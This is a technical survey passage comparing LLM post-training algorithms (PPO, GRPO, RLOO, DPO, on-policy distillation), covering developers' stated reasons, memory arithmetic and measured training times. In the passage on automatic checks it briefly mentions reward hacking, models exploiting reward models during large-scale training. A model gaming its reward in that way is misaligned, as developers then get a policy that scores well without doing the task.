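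Shao and colleagues also tried a version of GRPO that assigns credit to individual steps, using a process reward model to score each step of a solution. GRPO normalises these scores across the whole group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. If the three steps of a solution have normalised scores of +1, +0.5 and −1.5, the tokens in them get advantages of 0, −1 and −1.5. This version did better than ordinary GRPO on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but it needs a reward model that can judge unfinished solutions, which is difficult to train.

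### Why automatic checks suit GRPO

GRPO removes the critic. The reward model becomes unnecessary when the reward is verifiable. Wolfe calls it a common misconception that GRPO itself removes the reward model, and points out that the original experiment used one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), for example, describes GRPO as a method that doesn't need a reward model.

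GRPO works well with checking answers against stored solutions. It needs scores for many answers to every prompt, and comparing a final answer with a stored solution takes almost no compute, whereas a reward model has to process all 64 answers. Generating the group is also easy, because a language model can start from the same prompt any number of times. Lambert contrasts this with robotics, where it is much less natural to try several actions from the same state.

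Rewards of 0 or 1 also make the group's statistics easy to interpret. The mean is the policy's success rate on that question, and if all the answers get the same reward, their advantages are exactly zero. A reward model almost never gives two answers the same score. If it scores eight equally good answers between 0.50 and 0.51, the differences may be noise, but dividing by their tiny standard deviation makes the advantages as large as those in a group with real differences.

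An automatic check also gives a single result at the end, which is all that ordinary GRPO can use. Because a check is usually harder to exploit than a reward model, developers can train for longer before reward hacking spoils the result. Wolfe quotes DeepSeek as saying that it avoided neural reward models for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early version of its reasoning model, because they may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training. Both points make automatic checks convenient to use with GRPO, but PPO can use them too.

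### REINFORCE and RLOO

GRPO was not the first method to do without a critic. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, treats the whole answer as one action and moves the policy's weights in the direction

( R − b ) · ∇log π(y|x)

where R is the answer's reward, including the KL penalty, and b is a baseline. The baseline can be as simple as the average of all the rewards so far in training. This costs almost nothing, but it ignores the difficulty of the prompt. If the average so far is 0.6, a wrong answer to a nearly impossible question gets −0.6, the same as a wrong answer to an easy one.

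REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) corrects this by sampling several answers to each prompt and comparing each with the average of the others:

A_i = r_i − (sum of the other rewards) / (G − 1)

Leaving out the answer's own reward keeps the baseline independent of the answer, so the estimate has no systematic error. GRPO includes the answer's own reward in the mean, but this makes little difference. Lambert shows that without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's advantage is RLOO's multiplied by (G − 1)/G. This factor is the same for every answer, so it only changes the size of the step. The methods compare as follows for the eight answers in the earlier example, without the KL penalty.

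| Method | Baseline | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no baseline | None | +1 | 0 |
| REINFORCE, running average of 0.6 | All rewards so far | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| RLOO | The other seven answers | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| GRPO without the division | All eight answers | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | All eight answers | +1.73 | −0.58 |

The remaining differences are that GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and puts the KL penalty in the objective, while RLOO subtracts it from the reward.

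*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argued for these simpler methods in RLHF. Its argument was that a fine-tuned language model is already good enough at the start of RLHF not to need PPO's safeguards against noisy updates. In the paper's PPO runs, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it slightly improved the results. Of the λ values tested, the highest reward came from λ = 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline.

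They then compared the methods, with GPT-4 judging each model's answers against those in the dataset. On Reddit summaries, RLOO with four answers per prompt won 77.9% of comparisons, REINFORCE with a running average won 70.7% and PPO won 67.6%. On dialogues with Llama-7B, the figures were 64.1%, 55.3% and 32.0%. The last figure probably exaggerates PPO's weakness. PPO's dialogue answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, which suggests that the PPO run had gone wrong. The summarisation results, where RLOO led PPO by about ten points, are more believable.

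Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, removed parts of GRPO to find out which ones matter. They trained three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 1,800 GSM8K problems, with eight answers per problem and automatic checks for correctness and format. The largest model's average score on five English mathematics benchmarks was 32.8% before training. GRPO raised it to 37.3%, and a version without clipping or the ratio ρ raised it to 38.3%. REINFORCE on the raw rewards, with no baseline, lowered it to 30.9%.

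Learning from wrong answers mattered too. Ordinary GRPO raised the smallest model's average from 19.8% to 25.6%. When Carrino and colleagues set all negative advantages to zero, training instead lowered it to 17.0%, and the model's answers collapsed to almost nothing within the first 20 steps. These are small models, and the version without clipping led by only one point, which is too little to call it better. The evidence for the group baseline, which GRPO shares with RLOO, is much stronger.

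## The reasons developers give

The main arguments for DPO and GRPO in the papers that introduced them were cost, simplicity and the difficulty of training a critic. Developers who adopted the methods had their own reasons, which many explained in their models' technical reports.

The comparison below covers well-known open models from 2023 to 2026 whose reports identify the algorithm and the training stage that used it. It is not a random sample. The models come from five developers: Hugging Face, Meta, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), DeepSeek, and Zhipu AI with Tsinghua University. These developers are not fully independent of one another. In the talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), Lambert lists three of the four models here that used DPO (Zephyr, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3) among his own projects.

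### DPO as a cheaper way to learn preferences

Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, was an early success for DPO outside the original paper. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (*Zephyr*, 2023) fine-tuned the open model Mistral-7B on about 200,000 dialogues that GPT-3.5 had written, then applied DPO to preference pairs based on GPT-4's ratings. They wrote that, unlike methods such as PPO, their approach needed "no human annotation and no sampling". Their training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

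Only the second of those savings comes from DPO, since PPO can also learn from an AI judge. Xwin-LM, a model from the same period, was trained with PPO in this way. Zephyr's results still made DPO look attractive. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores conversations from 1 to 10, Zephyr got 7.34, while Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which is ten times larger, got 6.86. Some of this performance came from Zephyr's base model, Mistral-7B, which already matched much larger models.

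Meta's choice of DPO for Llama 3 in 2024 is harder to explain by a small budget, since the company had pretrained the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, on about 16,000 GPUs. Its developers tried PPO and reported that DPO "required less compute for large-scale models and performed better", especially on tests of instruction following. They also called their procedure relatively simple and said that more complex reinforcement learning algorithms were less stable and harder to scale. This is the strongest endorsement of DPO from any large developer, but Meta published no figures from the comparison, so readers cannot tell how large the difference was or how carefully anyone had tuned PPO.

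Llama 3 also shows that a developer can adopt DPO and keep much of the older machinery. Meta trained the model in six rounds:

1. People compared answers from the latest models.
2. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.
3. The best current model wrote between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best one.
4. Supervised fine-tuning taught the next model to imitate those answers, along with other data.
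5. DPO trained it on preference pairs, mostly from the most recent comparisons.

Meta therefore still needed a reward model and had to generate text, but it avoided using a critic and generating answers inside the training loop. Because each round used fresh comparisons, the procedure resembled iterative DPO more than the single pass over a fixed dataset that Rafailov and colleagues had tested.

Ai2's reasons were more openly about money. In *Tulu 3* (2024), the developers chose DPO for its "relative simplicity and speed" while they were working out which preference data to use. They tried more than a dozen mixtures of data, and a small extra cost per run can become a large one over a whole project. Each new mixture takes one training run with DPO, whereas PPO requires a new reward model and then a reinforcement learning run. The reward model adds a further difficulty, because one that does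 well on benchmarks doesn't reliably produce a better policy.

Later in the project, Ai2 compared DPO and PPO on the same prompts. PPO scored slightly lower on average, even though it ran for about seven times as long on twice as many machines. The developers hadn't tuned the reward model, and they acknowledged that more computing or tuning might well have improved PPO's results. They concluded that with limited resources DPO "seems more economical", which is a more modest claim than Meta's.

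Ai2 modified the original DPO loss by dividing each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer, to counter the bias towards long answers. In early tests, only this version improved on the starting model. The division makes the log-ratios much smaller, so Ai2 needed a larger β and set it to 5. For an answer of 200 tokens, this has the same effect as a β of 0.025 in the original loss.

A year later, Ai2 used DPO again for a different reason. *Olmo 3* (2025) observes that most open reasoning models left out preference tuning because people had mostly seen it as a way to match human values. Ai2 used it instead as "contrastive learning that drives capability gains". Further fine-tuning on answers from Qwen3 32B, a strong open model from Alibaba, had made Ai2's model worse, so the developers paired each of those answers with one from Qwen3 0.6B, a far weaker model. They assumed the larger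 model's answer was better, without having anyone judge the individual pairs, and used DPO to train on the difference.

This worked on the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. Its accuracy rose from 66.2% to 70.7% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and from 75.8% to 81.9% on a set of programming problems. But Ai2 was considering DPO as an alternative to more supervised fine-tuning, so the result is not a reason to prefer DPO to PPO.

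### GRPO as a way to train reasoning

DeepSeek used GRPO for general training before it became known as a method for reasoning. The reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, covered writing, role-playing and question answering as well as mathematics and code. Automatic checks scored the responses to some prompts, and a reward model scored the rest. The developers repeated the point from *DeepSeekMath* that GRPO avoids the need for a critic, which is typically as large as the model being trained. This matters more for a model with 671 billion parameters.

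*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made GRPO famous. DeepSeek trained the pretrained version of V3 with GRPO and automatic checks, with no supervised fine-tuning first. The resulting model, R1-Zero, reached 71.0% accuracy on the 2024 AIME, up from 15.6%. DeepSeek said it used GRPO "to save the training costs of RL", and added in a revised version of the paper that GRPO simplifies training.

The revised version also gives three more technical arguments against PPO. One is that PPO needs extra tuning to come close to GRPO's results, and this tuning takes computing time. Another is that the critic has to predict the final reward from the first part of an answer. That part is a poor guide to whether the end will be right, because reasoning models often revise their reasoning partway through a long answer.

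The remaining argument is that PPO's KL penalty discourages long answers. PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward at every token, so longer answers collect larger penalties. If the penalty averages 0.0001 per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens loses 0.1, while one of 10,000 tokens loses 1, the whole reward for being correct. DeepSeek suggested that this could stop answers from growing longer, and R1-Zero's answers grew a great deal as it learned to reason. The argument makes sense, but it applies to where PPO puts the penalty, not to the critic, so a developer could keep PPO and move or remove the penalty.

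DeepSeek concluded that GRPO is the "more practical alternative", especially for large models trained with "constrained resources". It did not claim that GRPO produces a better model than well-tuned PPO.

The timing of GRPO's spread suggests that R1 mattered more than the original paper. *DeepSeekMath* came out in February 2024, but Ai2 still used PPO with verifiable rewards in Tülu 3 that November. A year later, Ai2 used a modified GRPO for the same kind of training in Olmo 3. Alibaba used GRPO for the reasoning stage of Qwen3 in 2025. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a 744-billion-parameter model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University whose reasoning stage "builds upon GRPO".

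Ai2 and Zhipu explained their changes to GRPO, but not why they had started from it instead of PPO. Zhipu removed the KL penalty to speed up improvement, and Ai2 removed both the penalty and the division by the standard deviation. GRPO had probably become the default by then. R1 came with downloadable weights, impressive scores and a published recipe, so a developer who wanted to reproduce it would naturally begin with the same algorithm. That choice is understandable, but R1's scores didn't show how much GRPO contributed. Zhipu later went back to using a critic in GLM-5.2.

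### The stated reasons compared

The table lists a reason only where developers linked it to their choice of method. "Simplicity" covers fewer components and an easier process. "Stability" includes claims that the alternative is hard to train or sensitive to its settings.

| Model and method | Computing cost | Simplicity | Stability | Quality | Safety | No reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
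| Zephyr, DPO | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Llama 3, DPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Tülu 3, DPO | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Olmo 3, DPO | – | – | – | Yes, compared with more fine-tuning | – | – |
| DeepSeekMath, GRPO | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3, GRPO | Implied | – | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1, GRPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, for long answers | – | – |
| Olmo 3, GRPO | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
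| GLM-5, GRPO | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |

Computing cost appears in six of the seven rows that contain any reason. Quality appears in fewer, and only Meta said that the new method had beaten PPO. No row gives safety as a reason, although several of these models were trained on safety data in the stages that used these methods.

A table like this relies on reports that developers write after choosing a method. If the method worked, they can easily say they chose it because it was cheaper. They rarely mention whether habit, the team's skills or the available code influenced the choice. However, Ai2 and DeepSeek both published comparisons with PPO that support what they said about cost, and both acknowledged that PPO could perform about as well.

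### Two changes, often in the same pipeline

Developers did not make a single move from PPO to DPO and then to GRPO, as the order of the training stages shows.

| Model | Year | Training after the first supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 2023 | DPO on pairs rated by GPT-4 |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | DPO on human comparisons, with more fine-tuning in each of six rounds |
| Tülu 3 | 2024 | DPO on pairs rated by an AI judge, then PPO with verifiable rewards |
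| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | GRPO with automatic checks and a reward model |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | GRPO with automatic checks, more fine-tuning, then GRPO with checks and reward models |
| Olmo 3 | 2025 | DPO on pairs from a strong and a weak model, then modified GRPO with automatic checks and an AI judge |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | Modified GRPO for reasoning, reinforcement learning for agent tasks and general use, then distillation |

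In the first three models, DPO replaces PPO for preference tuning. GRPO spread mainly through training on verifiable rewards, a newer stage that InstructGPT didn't have. Between Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, for example, Ai2 kept DPO for the preference pairs but replaced PPO with GRPO in the verifiable-rewards stage that followed.

The two methods can also complement each other. Ai2 found that reinforcement learning improved Olmo 3 more after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning. Each stage partly offset the other's side effects. For the 32-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, from 69.1% to 78.6%. But it lowered the score on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow precise instructions, from 83.9% to 80.6%. The GRPO stage then raised IFEval to 89.0% and lowered AlpacaEval to 74.2%.

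DeepSeek is the main exception to this division of labour. It did not need DPO for preferences in V3 or R1, because it had already built a system for GRPO and could connect a reward model to it. For DeepSeek, GRPO replaced PPO entirely. R1's last stage used one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness.

### Why cheap methods were attractive

Cost matters most to developers who have to run many experiments on few machines. Hugging Face and Ai2 were in this position, and they also wanted others to be able to repeat their work. Tunstall and colleagues published their code, data and settings, so a university group with 16 GPUs for an afternoon could reproduce the DPO stage.

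Open training libraries saved developers engineering time. Zephyr's developers used TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models with reinforcement learning and related methods. One of the developers, Leandro von Werra, is the first author listed in citations of TRL. DPO was easy to add to such a library because it needs only a short new loss function. Ai2 maintained its own library, Open Instruct, and later published its modified GRPO there.

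Reusable datasets probably mattered as much as the code. Tunstall and colleagues wrote that collecting human feedback for large models often comes at "enormous cost". They instead used UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four answers each, all rated by GPT-4. For each prompt, they paired the best-rated answer with one of the other three, chosen at random. Developers can train a model directly on such pairs with DPO, as often as they like, without having any more answers rated.

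Many later projects reused the UltraFeedback dataset. Ai2 included about 42,000 examples from a cleaned version in the preference data for Tülu 3, and used UltraFeedback's procedure to create most of the rest. For Olmo 3, it reused about 33,000 of the dataset's prompts with new answers. Developers using GRPO have similarly reused public collections of mathematics and programming problems. Ai2 assembled about 105,000 prompts for Olmo 3's reasoning model, many of them from datasets that other groups had prepared for reinforcement learning.

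Limited access to chips may be part of the reason Chinese developers use GRPO, but the evidence is indirect. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, which NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The phrase "constrained resources" would fit a company in that situation, but it would also fit any university, and DeepSeek did not link GRPO to export controls. Zhipu adapted GLM-5 to run on seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei's Ascend, so the supply of chips clearly affected its engineering. Zhipu gave no sign that chip supply also affected its choice of GRPO.

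Post-training as a whole has become expensive despite cheaper algorithms. Lambert warned in November 2026 that complete post-training at the frontier was "rapidly becoming less accessible" because of the resources it needs, as pretraining had by early 2023. Removing the critic saves memory on each machine, but developers now run reinforcement learning for much longer, on tasks that can take an hour or more per attempt.

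### Training specialists and combining them

The newest recipes use reinforcement learning to train several specialist models and then combine their skills in one. Lambert traces one version, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, to MiMo-V2-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Distillation means training one model, the student, to match another, the teacher. "On-policy" means the student learns from text it generates itself.

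Developers first fine-tune a shared starting model. They then use supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train separate copies of it into specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding or agent tasks. Finally, a single student model generates answers to prompts from all these areas, and developers train it to match the probability that the relevant specialist assigns to each token.

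*GLM-5* gives the formula for a closely related method. The advantage of each token is

A = log( π_teacher(token) / π_student(token) )

where both probabilities depend on the prompt and the answer so far. Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.8. The advantage is log 1.6, or about +0.47, and training makes the token likelier. If the student gave another token 0.4 and the teacher gives it only 0.05, the advantage is log 0.125, or about −2.08, and training makes it much less likely. Averaged over the student's own text, this quantity is the negative of the KL divergence between student and teacher, so maximising it brings the two models together.

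This method removes more components than GRPO does. The student needs no critic, reward model or group of answers, because the teacher supplies a separate signal for every token. Zhipu therefore reduced the group size from 32 to 1 in this stage and used batches of 1,024 answers. The method also avoids giving every token in an answer the same credit, as GRPO does. However, developers must train the teachers first, which Zhipu did with reinforcement learning.

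Zhipu added distillation to improve the quality of the finished model. It trained GLM-5 in stages, with reasoning first and general conversation later, and training for a new goal could cause "cumulative degradation of previously acquired capabilities". Distillation at the end, using saved versions of GLM-5 from the end of earlier stages as teachers, helped the final model recover skills it had partly lost.

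DeepSeek went further in *DeepSeek-V4* by comparing the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, instead of only the token the student wrote, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). If the student writes a poor token, the simpler method shows only that the teacher gives it a low probability. The full comparison also shows which tokens the teacher gives higher probabilities. The survey suggests that losing this information may do more harm when many specialists are combined into one model than when there is a single teacher and the answers are short.

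The full comparison takes a lot of engineering. DeepSeek loads each teacher only when needed, stores the output of the teacher's last layer, and recalculates the probabilities from that output later. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the most powerful version of the resulting model outperformed all earlier open models on reasoning benchmarks.

DeepSeek used an earlier form of the idea in DeepSeek-V3. It trained expert models for areas such as mathematics and code, had them write answers, and fine-tuned the final model on the best ones. That version was offline, since the final model imitated finished text and got no guidance on its own mistakes. Distillation had also become a cheap way to train small models. DeepSeek found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on R1's answers worked better than training it directly with reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* likewise attributes the small Qwen3 models' lead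 on knowledge tests mainly to distillation from Alibaba's largest model.

In the lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026), Lambert names DeepSeek-V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models trained with several teachers, and notes that these specialist teachers still go through older kinds of post-training. Developers therefore still use GRPO and related methods in these pipelines, but much of that use is now to train models that nobody outside the company will use.

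### What closed laboratories disclose

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose very little about the algorithms behind their current models, so readers can't assume that the reasons in the table apply to those models. OpenAI disclosed more about its earlier InstructGPT models, including the objective, the size of every network and the strength of the KL penalty. A year later, when it released GPT-4, OpenAI credited improvements in factuality and behaviour to a "post-training alignment process", but the sentence doesn't specify an algorithm. Lambert quotes it as the first prominent public use of the term "post-training".

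Tunstall and colleagues faced the same lack of information in 2023. Their comparison of chat models lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 only as "RLHF", with no figure for their size. That label could refer to PPO, a simpler method such as REINFORCE or a method the company invented itself.

Lambert lists the latest GPT models among those that use multi-teacher distillation, but his slide cites no OpenAI document for this. He also reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning took 55% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in the last quarter of 2026, up from 5% in early 2024. If the estimate is roughly right, both companies depend heavily on reinforcement learning, and even a small saving per training run would be worth a great deal. They could also afford a critic more easily than Ai2, but neither has said publicly whether it uses one.

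## What the methods cost in memory, computing time and labour

Few of the developers who said they chose these methods to save computing resources published how much they saved. The memory saving is easy to estimate, because it depends mainly on how many networks a method trains and how many it keeps in memory without training.

### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model

In a common setup, which uses 16-bit numbers and the Adam algorithm to update the weights, training a parameter takes eight times as much memory as storing it. Each trained parameter takes 16 bytes: 2 for its value, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the value, and 8 for two running averages that Adam uses to set the size of each step. A frozen parameter takes only the 2 bytes for its value. A network with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 112 GB during training and 14 GB when frozen.

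The table below shows memory use in GB if every network has 7 billion parameters and stays in GPU memory throughout training. It leaves out the memory needed to generate text and to hold activations, the intermediate results that training has to keep.

| Method | Policy | Critic | Reference model | Reward model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | 112 | 112 | 14 | 14 | 252 |
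| PPO with an automatic check | 112 | 112 | 14 | – | 238 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 112 | – | 14 | 14 | 140 |
| GRPO with an automatic check | 112 | – | 14 | – | 126 |
| DPO | 112 | – | 14 | – | 126 |
| DPO with stored reference probabilities | 112 | – | – | – | 112 |

Nearly all of the memory saving comes from removing the critic. DPO needs half as much memory as PPO, but only 14 GB of the difference comes from removing the reward model. GRPO with an automatic check needs as much memory as ordinary DPO, although it is still a full reinforcement learning method. If the developer also drops the KL penalty, GRPO no longer needs the reference model and the total falls to 112 GB.

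These results depend heavily on the size of the critic. With a critic of 1 billion parameters, PPO would need 156 GB, and switching to GRPO would save only 10%. By the same arithmetic, the largest InstructGPT run needed about 3,260 GB for its four networks. Its critic had 6 billion parameters, compared with the policy's 175 billion, and took up 96 GB, or 3% of the total.

Adapters change the totals even more. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original model frozen. If the adapters add 1% to the number of parameters, the policy needs 14 GB for its frozen weights and about 1 GB for the adapters. Switching the adapters off restores the original model, so the developer doesn't need a separate reference model. DPO, and GRPO with an automatic check, each need about 15 GB. PPO with a separate critic and reward model needs about 44 GB, which is still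 much less than DPO needs without adapters. If the policy, critic and reward model all use adapters on the same frozen model, PPO needs only about 16 GB, almost as little as DPO and GRPO.

Adapters make this kind of training possible on a single GPU. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025), DPO runs with adapters took about two and a half hours on one NVIDIA A40, which has 48 GB of memory. However, adapters leave fewer weights to train, so the model may not learn as much.

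Large developers more often spread the networks over many GPUs, so that each holds a fraction of the weights. This leaves total memory unchanged and adds communication between machines. On eight GPUs with 80 GB each, PPO's 252 GB comes to 31.5 GB per GPU and DPO's 126 GB to about 16 GB. Both fit, but DPO leaves more room for larger batches. At 70 billion parameters, PPO's networks would need at least 32 such GPUs, while those of DPO, or GRPO with an automatic check, would need 16.

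Generating answers uses some of the memory that GRPO saves. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid computing them again. For a model built like Llama 2 7B, these take about 0.5 MB per token. A group of 64 answers with 1,024 tokens each, the size used for DeepSeekMath, would need about 34 GB if the model wrote them all at once, almost a third of what removing the critic saves. Newer designs store a quarter as much or less. Generating the group in smaller batches also reduces memory use, but takes longer.

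DPO also uses extra memory in a less obvious way, because standard code processes both answers in a pair together, which doubles the activations. To save memory when training the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, Ai2 processed the two answers separately and stored the reference probabilities in advance. In a test with Llama 3.1, training losses were almost identical with and without these changes.

### Small critics

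If the critic's size is the main problem, a developer could shrink the critic instead of removing it. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* with a method called AsyPPO. They found that a critic with 0.6 billion parameters could help train a policy with 8 billion, though not as well as a critic as large as the policy.

Averaging the predictions of two small critics barely helped at first. Both had started from the same pretrained model and been trained on the same answers, so they made nearly the same errors. Liu and colleagues then split the answers to each prompt between the critics, so the critics' predictions began to differ and averaging could cancel some of the errors.

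AsyPPO also uses the disagreement between the critics. It skips the policy update for the 20% of tokens on which they agree most, on the theory that the policy has little left to learn there. Like many reinforcement learning methods, it gives the policy a small bonus for keeping its choices varied, but withholds this bonus on the 20% of tokens where the critics disagree most. Many of those tokens are adverbs and interjections that don't affect the reasoning.

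For a policy with 14 billion parameters, a single critic with 1.7 billion failed, but two critics of that size worked. By the earlier arithmetic, the two together need about 54 GB, compared with 224 GB for a full-size critic. Measured peak memory with two critics was 20% lower than with ordinary PPO and close to GRPO's. Calculating from the trained weights alone gives a reduction of 38%, but activations and text generation also use memory, much of which doesn't depend on the critic.

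The saving in time was much smaller. AsyPPO took about 20 seconds less per training step than ordinary PPO, a saving of about 2.5% on steps of roughly 800 seconds. Step times probably understate the computing resources the critics use, because the policy ran on 16 GPUs and the critics ran on another 16. A developer without critics could have used those extra GPUs to generate answers.

With two critics of 4 billion parameters, AsyPPO scored about three points higher than GRPO on average across four mathematics benchmarks. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the average score from 4.6 to 23.8, while ordinary PPO reached 19.2. These results weaken the case that a critic takes too many computing resources for large models. However, the main runs used each batch of answers four times, and an accurate critic may matter more with reused answers than with fresh ones. AsyPPO also generated 32 answers per prompt,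 because each critic needs its own share, so it doesn't avoid GRPO's main use of computing time.

### Why generation dominates the running time

Counting arithmetic operations understates how much the methods differ in the resources they use. One pass is the work of running a network once over a finished answer. Training on the answer takes about three passes, one to make the predictions and roughly two to work out how to change the weights. These figures again assume that all networks are the same size.

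| Work per answer, in passes | PPO with a reward model | GRPO with a reward model | GRPO with an automatic check | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate the answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Score it with the reward model | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Run the reference model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Run the critic | 1 | – | – | – |
| Train the policy | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Train the critic | 3 | – | – | – |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

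When both use a reward model, GRPO needs 6 passes per answer and PPO needs 10, so GRPO does 40% less arithmetic per answer. But if GRPO generates two answers per prompt and PPO generates one, GRPO needs 12 passes per prompt, more than PPO's 10. DPO needs 8 passes for each pair of answers, only slightly fewer than PPO needs for one answer.

In practice, PPO can take many times as long as DPO because it generates answers during training, which is far slower than making a single pass over finished text. A network can process all the tokens of a finished text at once, but it must generate new ones one at a time. For each new token, the GPU must read all the weights from memory, which is 14 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model, and its arithmetic units are idle for much of that time.

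In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that generation took up more than 95% of PPO's training time. That left less than 5% for the critic, the reward model and all the weight updates, so removing the critic from such a run saves memory but almost no time.

A simple formula gives the point at which GRPO becomes slower. Let g be the share of PPO's time that goes on generation, and c the critic's share. If GRPO's groups make generation take k times as long, GRPO is slower than PPO once

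(k − 1) · g > c

With g at 0.95 and c at 0.04, this happens when generation takes about 4% longer. With g at 0.5 and c at 0.25, GRPO could spend up to 50% longer on generation and still come out ahead. (The formula ignores the work of training on the extra answers, which would count further against GRPO.)

A group of 16 answers usually takes less than 16 times as long as one answer, because a GPU can generate many answers at once. Ivison and colleagues timed PPO with batches of different sizes. Dividing their running times by the number of batches gives about four minutes for a batch of 64 answers, including training, about six minutes for 512 and about eight for 1,024. The largest batch therefore had 16 times as many answers as the smallest but took only twice as long. Once the hardware is fully occupied, time rises in proportion to the number of answers.

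GRPO clearly saves time when PPO would have generated just as many answers. This is common in training for reasoning, where developers often sample several answers per prompt with either algorithm. GRPO then saves the time PPO would spend on the critic, which is a small share of the total if the answers are long.

### Measured running times

The most direct comparisons of DPO and PPO come from researchers who ran both on the same data. Ivison and colleagues trained 13-billion-parameter models on about 61,000 preference pairs, using Google's TPUv3 chips. PPO took three days, plus about 10 hours to train the reward model. DPO took 9 hours, even though it went through the data three times and PPO only once. Including the reward model, PPO took about nine times as long. The difference in chip time could be nearly twice as large, because PPO ran on a group of 256 and DPO may have used a group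 of 128.

Much of this difference came from inefficient generation. In a separate test, larger batches cut PPO's training from 60 hours to 12. That would bring the total, including the reward model, to about 22 hours, less than two and a half times DPO's. The faster run's average score was 61.1, compared with 61.7 for the slower run and 61.0 for DPO on that dataset.

The difference was even larger in Ai2's comparison for Tülu 3, where the 28-hour PPO run used 14 times as much machine time as the 4-hour DPO run.

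*TUR-DPO* (2026) reports a much smaller difference. Training a model until its answers won 65% of comparisons on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues took 48 GPU-hours on NVIDIA A100s with DPO and 67 with PPO, or 1.4 times as many. (A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour.) These figures are uncertain because the paper's estimates of carbon emissions imply twice as many GPU-hours for both methods, though the ratio is the same either way.

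Recent papers give running times for GRPO but rarely for a comparable PPO run. *RPO* (2026) reports that one pass through the training data with GRPO took 105.7 hours for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on eight A100s. The paper's own method took 37.4 hours because it reuses cached parts of earlier reasoning, so the policy generates less text. This saving of nearly two thirds is further evidence that generation takes up much of GRPO's running time. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives times for a variant of GRPO on eight NVIDIA H100s, which are faster than A100s. Training took about 12 hours for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and about 38 hours for one with 8 billion, or roughly three times as long for a model 13 times larger.

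| Run | Parameters | Hardware | Time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Tülu 3 | 8 billion | 8 H100s | 10 hours | 80 |
| PPO with verifiable rewards, Tülu 3 | 8 billion | 8 GPUs | 65 hours | 520 |
| DPO, Tülu 3 | 70 billion | 64 H100s | 19 hours | 1,216 |
| PPO with verifiable rewards, Tülu 3 | 70 billion | 48 GPUs | 60 hours | 2,880 |
| GRPO, *RPO* | 7 billion | 8 A100s | 105.7 hours | 846 |
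| GRPO variant, *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* | 8 billion | 8 H100s | 38.3 hours | 307 |

At around 8 billion parameters, the DPO runs in this table took tens of GPU-hours and the reinforcement learning runs took hundreds, with or without a critic. The runs had different goals, data and answer lengths, so they can't be used to rank PPO against GRPO.

### Code and settings

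DPO saves more labour than GRPO because it removes the software that generates answers, scores them and repeatedly copies the new weights to the model generating the answers. GRPO removes only the code for the critic. In his December 2026 lecture, Lambert describes reinforcement learning at the frontier as "mostly an engineering, stability, and throughput problem".

Ai2's code for Tülu 3 shows some of the engineering involved. Some GPUs only generated answers while others trained the policy, so that neither group stood idle. The policy therefore always learned from the second-newest batch of answers. Ai2 also had to switch off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Otherwise the policy would give the same token different probabilities during generation and training, which would disturb PPO's clipping.

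PPO also leaves many small decisions to the programmer. Ivison and colleagues compared their implementation with four others on eight details, such as whether to start the critic from the reward model and whether to penalise unfinished answers. Only one of the eight was the same in all five, so a developer who reads that another group used PPO still has a lot to work out.

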